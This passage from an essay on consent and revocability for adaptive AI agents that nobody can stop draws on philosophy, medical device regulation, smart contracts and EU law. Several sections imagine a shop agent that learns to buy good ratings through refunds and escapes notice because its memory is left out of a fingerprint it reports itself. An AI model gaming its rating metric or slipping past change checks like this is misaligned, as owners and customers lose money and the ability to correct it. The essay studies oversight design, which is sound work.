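Dougherty holds that present refusal generally outweighs past consent, provided the refusal is "well-formed", meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind when they withdraw consent. If the Sirens' song drives Odysseus mad, his refusal isn't well-formed and his earlier consent still counts. Dougherty's other example is a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, can't bear the pain and fear, and asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because the patient is too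 disturbed for the refusal to count.

Sun disagrees about the surgeon, comparing the patient to a woman who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to continue. A partner who carried on would be committing rape, and the more frightened she was, the worse it would be. On this view, pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent, and calm people tend to underestimate how strong these feelings will be.

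Sun still thinks it can be right to override a refusal. A woman might tell her family that if she ever becomes suicidal, they should get her into hospital even against her will. Later she has a breakdown and begs them not to. Sun thinks they should go ahead, but that it is appropriate for them to feel guilty because they are acting without her consent. By the same reasoning, the crew could be right to keep Odysseus tied up even though he no longer consents.

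The disagreement is harder to settle when the person who changes their mind is calm. The philosopher Andy Egan imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song gives Odysseus a new, perfectly rational wish to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the crew must release him. But when Egan presented the case at a conference in 2013, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up.

A shop owner who wants to stop their agent usually has a better claim to be heard than Odysseus did when he asked to be untied. He learned nothing from the song that would justify changing course, so his earlier judgement was better informed. An owner who wants to stop the agent in March has seen three months of its refunds. Dougherty argues that a person's present refusal should override their earlier consent partly because people gain evidence over time, which usually makes their beliefs more accurate. This reason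 is especially strong for an adaptive agent, because much of the evidence about it doesn't exist at launch.

Some owners, like Odysseus, may expect their own judgment to fail later. An owner who knows that they panic after every bad review could ask the vendor to wait 48 hours before acting on a cancellation, except after a data leak. If the agent really is wasting 60 dollars a day, the delay costs 120 dollars. Another owner may fear growing too attached to the agent after two years of its cheerful reports. They could instruct their accountant now to stop it if refunds ever pass 5% of sales, whatever the owner says at the time. Under both precommitments, somebody can still stop the agent.

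### Nobles, tenants and tattoos

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a fortune. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel committed to two different people.

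Sun uses the story to argue that people can lack full authority to bind their future selves. If the young man had that authority, his older self's plea would carry no weight with his wife, but it does. This evidence is fairly weak, since the plea could also move her because she loves him. The story is more useful for showing that the wife can still cancel the document even though her husband can't. The crew can likewise untie Odysseus, and someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it.

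Dougherty exempts binding contracts from the general rule. Some landlords can't cancel a lease early, and nearly all have to give notice before evicting a tenant. A written contract leaves little doubt about what each side agreed to, and both sides can plan because it is binding. Dougherty thinks the case for holding someone to their consent is strongest when the other party relies heavily on it and the person who consented has relatively little to lose. A lease usually passes this test, and most leases also expire, whereas a contract of indentured servitude fails it badly.

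Other commitments are permanent because the act is finished. In another of Dougherty's examples, a woman who has recently become a hipster asks for a fashionable tattoo that she will later regret. Dougherty thinks it is permissible to give her the tattoo if she will enjoy it for long enough. Its effects may be irreversible, but she could have revoked her permission until the needle touched her skin. The same is true of most operations. The surgeon also needs no further permission once the operation is over, and a tattoo doesn't modify itself as these AI agents do.

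An unstoppable agent is unlike either group, because it keeps acting and nobody can release whoever launched it from the arrangement. The closest comparison is probably parenthood. Parents create someone who will learn, act unpredictably and eventually leave their control, and few people think this invalidates the decision to have a child. But children grow up to be responsible for their own conduct, and if they harm others as adults, the police can restrain them. An agent that nobody can stop would also be unpredictable, but neither safeguard would apply to it.

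People can often make a firm commitment without making their consent irrevocable. Dougherty describes a man, Alfred, who has long wanted an earring but always loses his nerve. Alfred could promise not to back out, and to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. He would then have a strong reason to go through with it, but nobody could rightly pierce his ear if he refused. A cancellation fee works the same way between an owner and a vendor.

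### Services that nobody can switch off

Some people want software that its launcher can't withdraw. A smart contract is a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If the developers give up every power to change or stop it, users don't have to trust them not to raise the price, shut out a political opponent or close the service when they lose interest.

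Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, shows both sides of this argument. Its developers gave up control of its main contracts in 2020. Someone donating to a banned opposition party could then rely on the service even if a government threatened the developers, but so could thieves. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying criminals had laundered billions of dollars through it, but the contracts kept running. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can own or control are not property it can block.

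The argument from reliability works well for fixed software, because users can inspect the code and know that it won't change. Users can rely on an adaptive agent to keep running, but they can't rely on what it will do. An agent whose launcher can't censor anyone might still learn to turn away customers who write in a particular dialect, and nobody could correct it. Dougherty's test for binding contracts also weighs against binding the launcher. Users may rely on the agent heavily, but nobody can write down in advance exactly what it will do, and its launcher may have a great deal to lose.

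Users can get most of the benefit if no single person can stop the agent. Suppose five people hold keys, and any three can stop it together. If each has a 90% chance of responding in a real emergency, the chance that at least three respond is about 99%. If each has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three do so is under 1%. These figures assume that the five act independently, so they are too optimistic if all five live under the same government. Users would still depend much less on the launcher's whims, and the keyholders could still stop the agent if it became dangerous.

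### Limits fixed before launch

Dougherty points out that consent can be irrevocable but conditional. A woman could irrevocably allow a neighbour to cross her lawn on a certain day, provided she still wants this when the day comes. This works much like revocable consent. But a condition can also be independent of what the person wants at the time. An owner could permit the agent to act only while its spending stays below a fixed sum. The owner would then have no say until spending reached that sum.

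#### Spending caps

A spending cap that the agent can't alter lets the owner know one figure, the most that the agent can pay out in the period the cap covers. If nobody can stop the agent, a cap of 2,000 dollars a month allows losses of 24,000 dollars in a year and 240,000 in ten. To limit the total, the owner needs a lifetime budget, such as a single deposit of 10,000 dollars with no way for the agent to get more.

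A lifetime budget can sometimes keep consent meaningful without revocability. The prepaid agent that buys advertisements from a fixed list can lose only its deposit, so its launcher can give meaningful consent even though nobody can withdraw it. But the budget is enough only because this agent can do so little. A customer-service agent with an empty account could still promise refunds in the shop's name, and the owner might have to honour them.

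Caps that limit the owner's losses can also push the harm onto customers. If the agent has spent its monthly budget on good ratings by the twentieth, it will turn away people with broken kettles for the rest of the month.

#### Proof before each change

A stricter design would let the agent change itself only after proving that the change is acceptable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but it must first prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its goal.

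The proof removes uncertainty only about what it covers, so its value depends on what the designers ask the agent to prove. Suppose they measure utility by customer ratings. The agent might correctly prove that paying for ratings will raise them, and then rewrite itself to do so. Requiring proof that every new version will refuse payments without a matching order number would protect the owner better. If the proof is sound and its assumptions about the payment system hold, this protection lasts without monitoring.

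Designers also have to decide what counts as a change. If they require proofs only for new code, the agent can pick up the ratings habit from a note in its memory. If they require a proof for every note, they need a precise definition of a harmless note, which nobody has. Proofs can therefore protect specific properties of an unstoppable agent, but they can't show that its behaviour as a whole will stay acceptable.

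#### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with diagnostic software that keeps learning. They have mostly approved "locked" systems, which stop learning before doctors use them. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that makers of adaptive systems submit a plan stating how the system would change, within what limits, and how they would manage the risks. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) explain in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that the agency suggested such a plan could make continuing regulatory review unnecessary.

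Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022, under the name "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. In guidance issued in December 2024, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

The shop's vendor could offer a similar plan. It might let the agent change the wording of its replies but not its grounds for refunds, and require each new version to pass 500 test conversations before taking effect. The owner would then know what kinds of change to expect and how each version would be tested, but not what the agent would do in conversations unlike the tests.

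Hatherley and Sparrow report that critics faulted the FDA for saying little in its early proposal about how to monitor devices in use, and even for suggesting that makers could monitor their own. They add that copies of one system diverge when they learn at different sites, so regulators may need to monitor each copy separately. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

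A change plan also works only if someone can withhold a version that fails its tests. The vendor can do this if updates pass through its computers. If the agent updates itself and nobody can intervene, the plan is only a prediction of how the agent will change.

### Consent that expires

An owner can limit how long their permission lasts rather than trying to limit what the agent becomes. They might consent for 90 days, or until the agent changes in some stated way, and then decide again. They still know just as little at launch, but less depends on what they don't know because they will have seen how the agent behaves before they renew their consent.

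#### Deciding when to ask again

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) sets out detailed rules for when an agent's consent to using another agent's services should lapse. Before the shop's agent books a parcel with a delivery company's agent, for example, it would have to read the company's terms and record whether it understood and accepted each clause. The shop's agent gives this consent on the shop's behalf, so it differs from the owner's consent to the launch, but an owner could adopt the same rules.

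New consent is needed when the company changes its terms, when the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts acting for someone else. To detect a change in capabilities, the software computes a "fingerprint", a short code based on the agent's model, its list of tools and the settings that guide its reasoning. If the fingerprint changes, the agent can't use the service again without new consent. Kadaboina checked this rule and eight others with software that explores every state a system can reach. The check found no violations, but it covered only a few changes of terms and capabilities.

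An owner who relied on this fingerprint would miss the ratings habit. The fingerprint leaves out what the agent has written in its memory, so a note linking refunds to ratings wouldn't trigger a new request, although rewording one sentence of the agent's instructions would. Kadaboina acknowledges that it is unclear which changes are "material" and leaves the question to a later version. The agent also reports its own fingerprint, which the other side cannot verify.

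The vendor could compute the fingerprint itself and include the memory, but the memory changes after every conversation, so the owner might receive 50 consent requests a day. The requests also have to go to the owner. In *Anumati*, the changed agent gives the new consent, and an agent that had started buying ratings would be a poor judge of whether it should continue.

Two other features would suit the shop better. An agent that disputes one clause loses only the functions governed by that clause, so an owner could refuse a new refund tool while letting the agent answer messages. Kadaboina also suggests a grace period, in which an agent whose consent has lapsed finishes its current tasks but starts no new ones. Customers the agent had already promised refunds would then get them.

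#### When people stop reading

Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that kept users out until they had accepted the latest terms. It recorded exactly which version each person had accepted and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a similar problem among doctors, who can become so used to automated warnings that they ignore important ones.

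Asking more often can therefore make things worse. Suppose that a bad habit begins at a random moment, and that the owner has a probability q of noticing it at each renewal. If renewals are T days apart, the first comes after T/2 days on average. The owner needs 1/q renewals on average to notice the habit, so the expected delay is

T/2 + T × (1/q − 1) = T × (1/q − 1/2)

The table applies this to a habit that costs the shop 60 dollars a day. The chances of noticing it are invented, and they fall as the requests become more frequent.

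| Time between renewals | Chance of noticing each time | Expected delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90% | 55 days | 3,300 dollars |
| 30 days | 80% | 22.5 days | 1,350 dollars |
| 7 days | 40% | 14 days | 840 dollars |
| 1 day | 3% | about 33 days | about 1,970 dollars |

With these figures, weekly renewal works best and daily renewal is worse than monthly. The best interval depends on how quickly owners' attention fades. A vendor could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless test change and checking whether owners notice it.

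#### Dynamic consent

Medical researchers have proposed "dynamic consent", in which patients update their preferences through a website or app as new uses of their data emerge. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) compares it with broad consent and with "tiered" consent, which offers several levels of data sharing, and concludes that none of the three fully reconciles complete disclosure with what is practical.

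The case for asking for consent again is stronger when the system keeps learning. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a patient who returns to a clinic for treatment guided by an adaptive system may receive noticeably different treatment from last time, so a standard leaflet may not be enough for informed consent. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (2025) warns that continued learning can invalidate earlier explanations. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (2026) recommends continuous disclosure, with consent that people can update as the processing of their data changes.

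Dynamic consent isn't really an alternative to revocability, because a patient who can change their preferences at any time can also withdraw consent. It makes the power to revoke easier to use by telling people when there is something new to decide, but this does little for someone who ignores the messages.

#### What happens if nobody answers

A fixed expiry date can work even for an inattentive owner, if the agent stops when it gets no reply. The shop's bank could issue the agent a payment key that expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it. If the owner forgets, falls ill or dies, the payments end without anyone having to notice a problem. If silence counts as renewal, the agent keeps its access and the expiry date has almost no effect.

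An owner could even give up the right to cancel during the 90 days, as in a short lease. Their consent could still be meaningful if the possible losses over that period were small enough. The agent would stop only on a date set in advance, when its key expires. The arrangement fails if the agent has its own money or another way to reach customers by then. It also would not protect against a leak of customers' addresses on the second day.

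### Institutions that act on people's behalf

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Steinberg observes that people seem able to give valid consent in some settings where they can't know what they are agreeing to, and attributes this to the institutions around them. If those institutions protect people's autonomy in the right ways, consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, and the same could hold for AI that changes after people accept its terms.

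In a drug trial, an ethics committee has reviewed the plans, doctors monitor the volunteers' health, and the organisers can halt the trial if people fall ill. Volunteers still don't know every risk, but they have good reason to expect that somebody competent will discover the others and respond.

This explanation helps customers more than the other substitutes do, because customers can't set the agent's budget or renew its payment key. It is also consistent with Levinson and Pozen's findings on American law in *Disconsents* (2026). They argue that the law increasingly relies on consent in areas from data privacy to employment, even as inequality, missing information and predictable errors of judgement have weakened that consent. They conclude that changing the rules of consent alone will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. For example, a clearer notice in the chat window does little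 for a customer who has no other shop to go to.

But institutions can change as well. UK Biobank replaced its independent ethics council with an in-house committee, which shows that donors may consent under one form of oversight and end up with another. Someone who relies on an institution because they can't foresee an agent's behaviour also has to judge whether the institution will last.

#### Treating continued learning as research

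Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, propose using an existing institution. Developers are doing research when they first train a medical system on patients' data, and the same kind of activity continues if the system keeps training on new patients' data in the clinic. Most patients would get the same benefit from a version that didn't learn from them, so the learning mainly serves future patients.

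The maker also has a conflict of interest. Its product improves with every patient, so it has a reason to encourage doctors to use the system on patients who don't need it, especially those whose rare conditions would provide valuable data. Patients may have to undergo extra tests to supply that data. Sparrow and colleagues therefore think that patients should have the protections of research subjects, including review by an ethics board and usually written consent. If the risk is low enough, the board could accept spoken consent or waive the requirement.

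They make an exception for learning that serves only the patient who supplies the data, such as an implant learning to predict that person's epileptic seizures. The exception no longer applies if the maker uses the results to improve other people's devices.

Some ethicists would instead treat continued learning as part of a "learning healthcare system", in which hospitals routinely study their own work to improve it. They would base the amount of oversight on each activity's risks and benefits, whether or not anyone calls it research. Sparrow and colleagues reply that, even when the risk is small, a patient has a different relationship with someone who wants their data than with a doctor. A shop has no ethics board and no duty like a doctor's, so oversight in proportion to risk seems the easier model for it to follow.

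An ethics board can't foresee what an adaptive system will learn any better than a patient can. But it can ask for evidence that patients would not know to request, refuse approval, and end research that has become too dangerous. Ending the research helps only if someone can switch the system off. Jenkins and colleagues list related questions that remain open, including when a single certification is enough, who may suspend or revoke it, and what evidence would justify certifying a changed agent again.

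#### Letting a few agents learn first

Sparrow and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce how much is unknown when people consent. A maker could let a small group of devices keep learning, treat that as research, and later pass on the results to other devices. Similarly, a vendor could let its agent learn in ten shops whose owners had volunteered, test what the agent had learned, and then sell everyone else a version that no longer changes.

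Later buyers would consent to a fixed agent with a record of behaviour, so they would know much more than the volunteers did. Their customers could still do things the agent had not encountered, and the buyers would have to decide again about each new version. The ten volunteers would take on most of the risk, and they would still need a way to stop the agent.

Shared learning can also leave some people worse off. Sparrow and colleagues warn that when devices pool what they learn, some patients who contributed data will get worse treatment after an update, because a system that suits most patients may not suit them. Similarly, a shop that sells hearing aids to elderly customers might contribute to an update that works better for clothes shops and worse for its own customers. Its owner would have good reason to refuse the update, but could do so only if the vendor let them keep the old version.

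### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning after they are sold. The rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so an ordinary refund agent probably falls outside them. Makers must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence what the system learns next, as happens when an agent records refunds as successes because they earned high ratings. They must also give the people overseeing the system a stop button or a similar way to interrupt it. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the maker described it in the original one, much as in the FDA's plans.

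Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A clinic or employer that wants to rely on one of these duties should check which date applies.

Since September 2025, another EU law, the Data Act, has required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to end or interrupt their operation. The requirement wouldn't cover Tornado Cash or an agent that pays refunds, because neither carries out a data-sharing agreement. In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the requirement.

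The revised Product Liability Directive concerns compensation. As Jenkins and colleagues note, it makes clear that software can count as a product, which makes its maker liable even without being at fault. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover harms such as injury and damage to people's private property, but not a shop's lost profits.

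Liability reduces one kind of ignorance, because people know when they consent that the maker may have to pay if the agent injures them. It also gives the maker a reason to test the agent before selling it. But an injured person can recover money only if they can prove their case against a company that still exists and can pay, and compensation doesn't stop the agent from injuring someone else.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Law can supply the authority and procedures, and can require a maker to provide information. It can also require the maker to build in a way to stop the agent, but only before launch. If an agent without one is already running beyond anyone's control, a court can fine whoever launched it or order them to stop it, but the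 agent will keep running.
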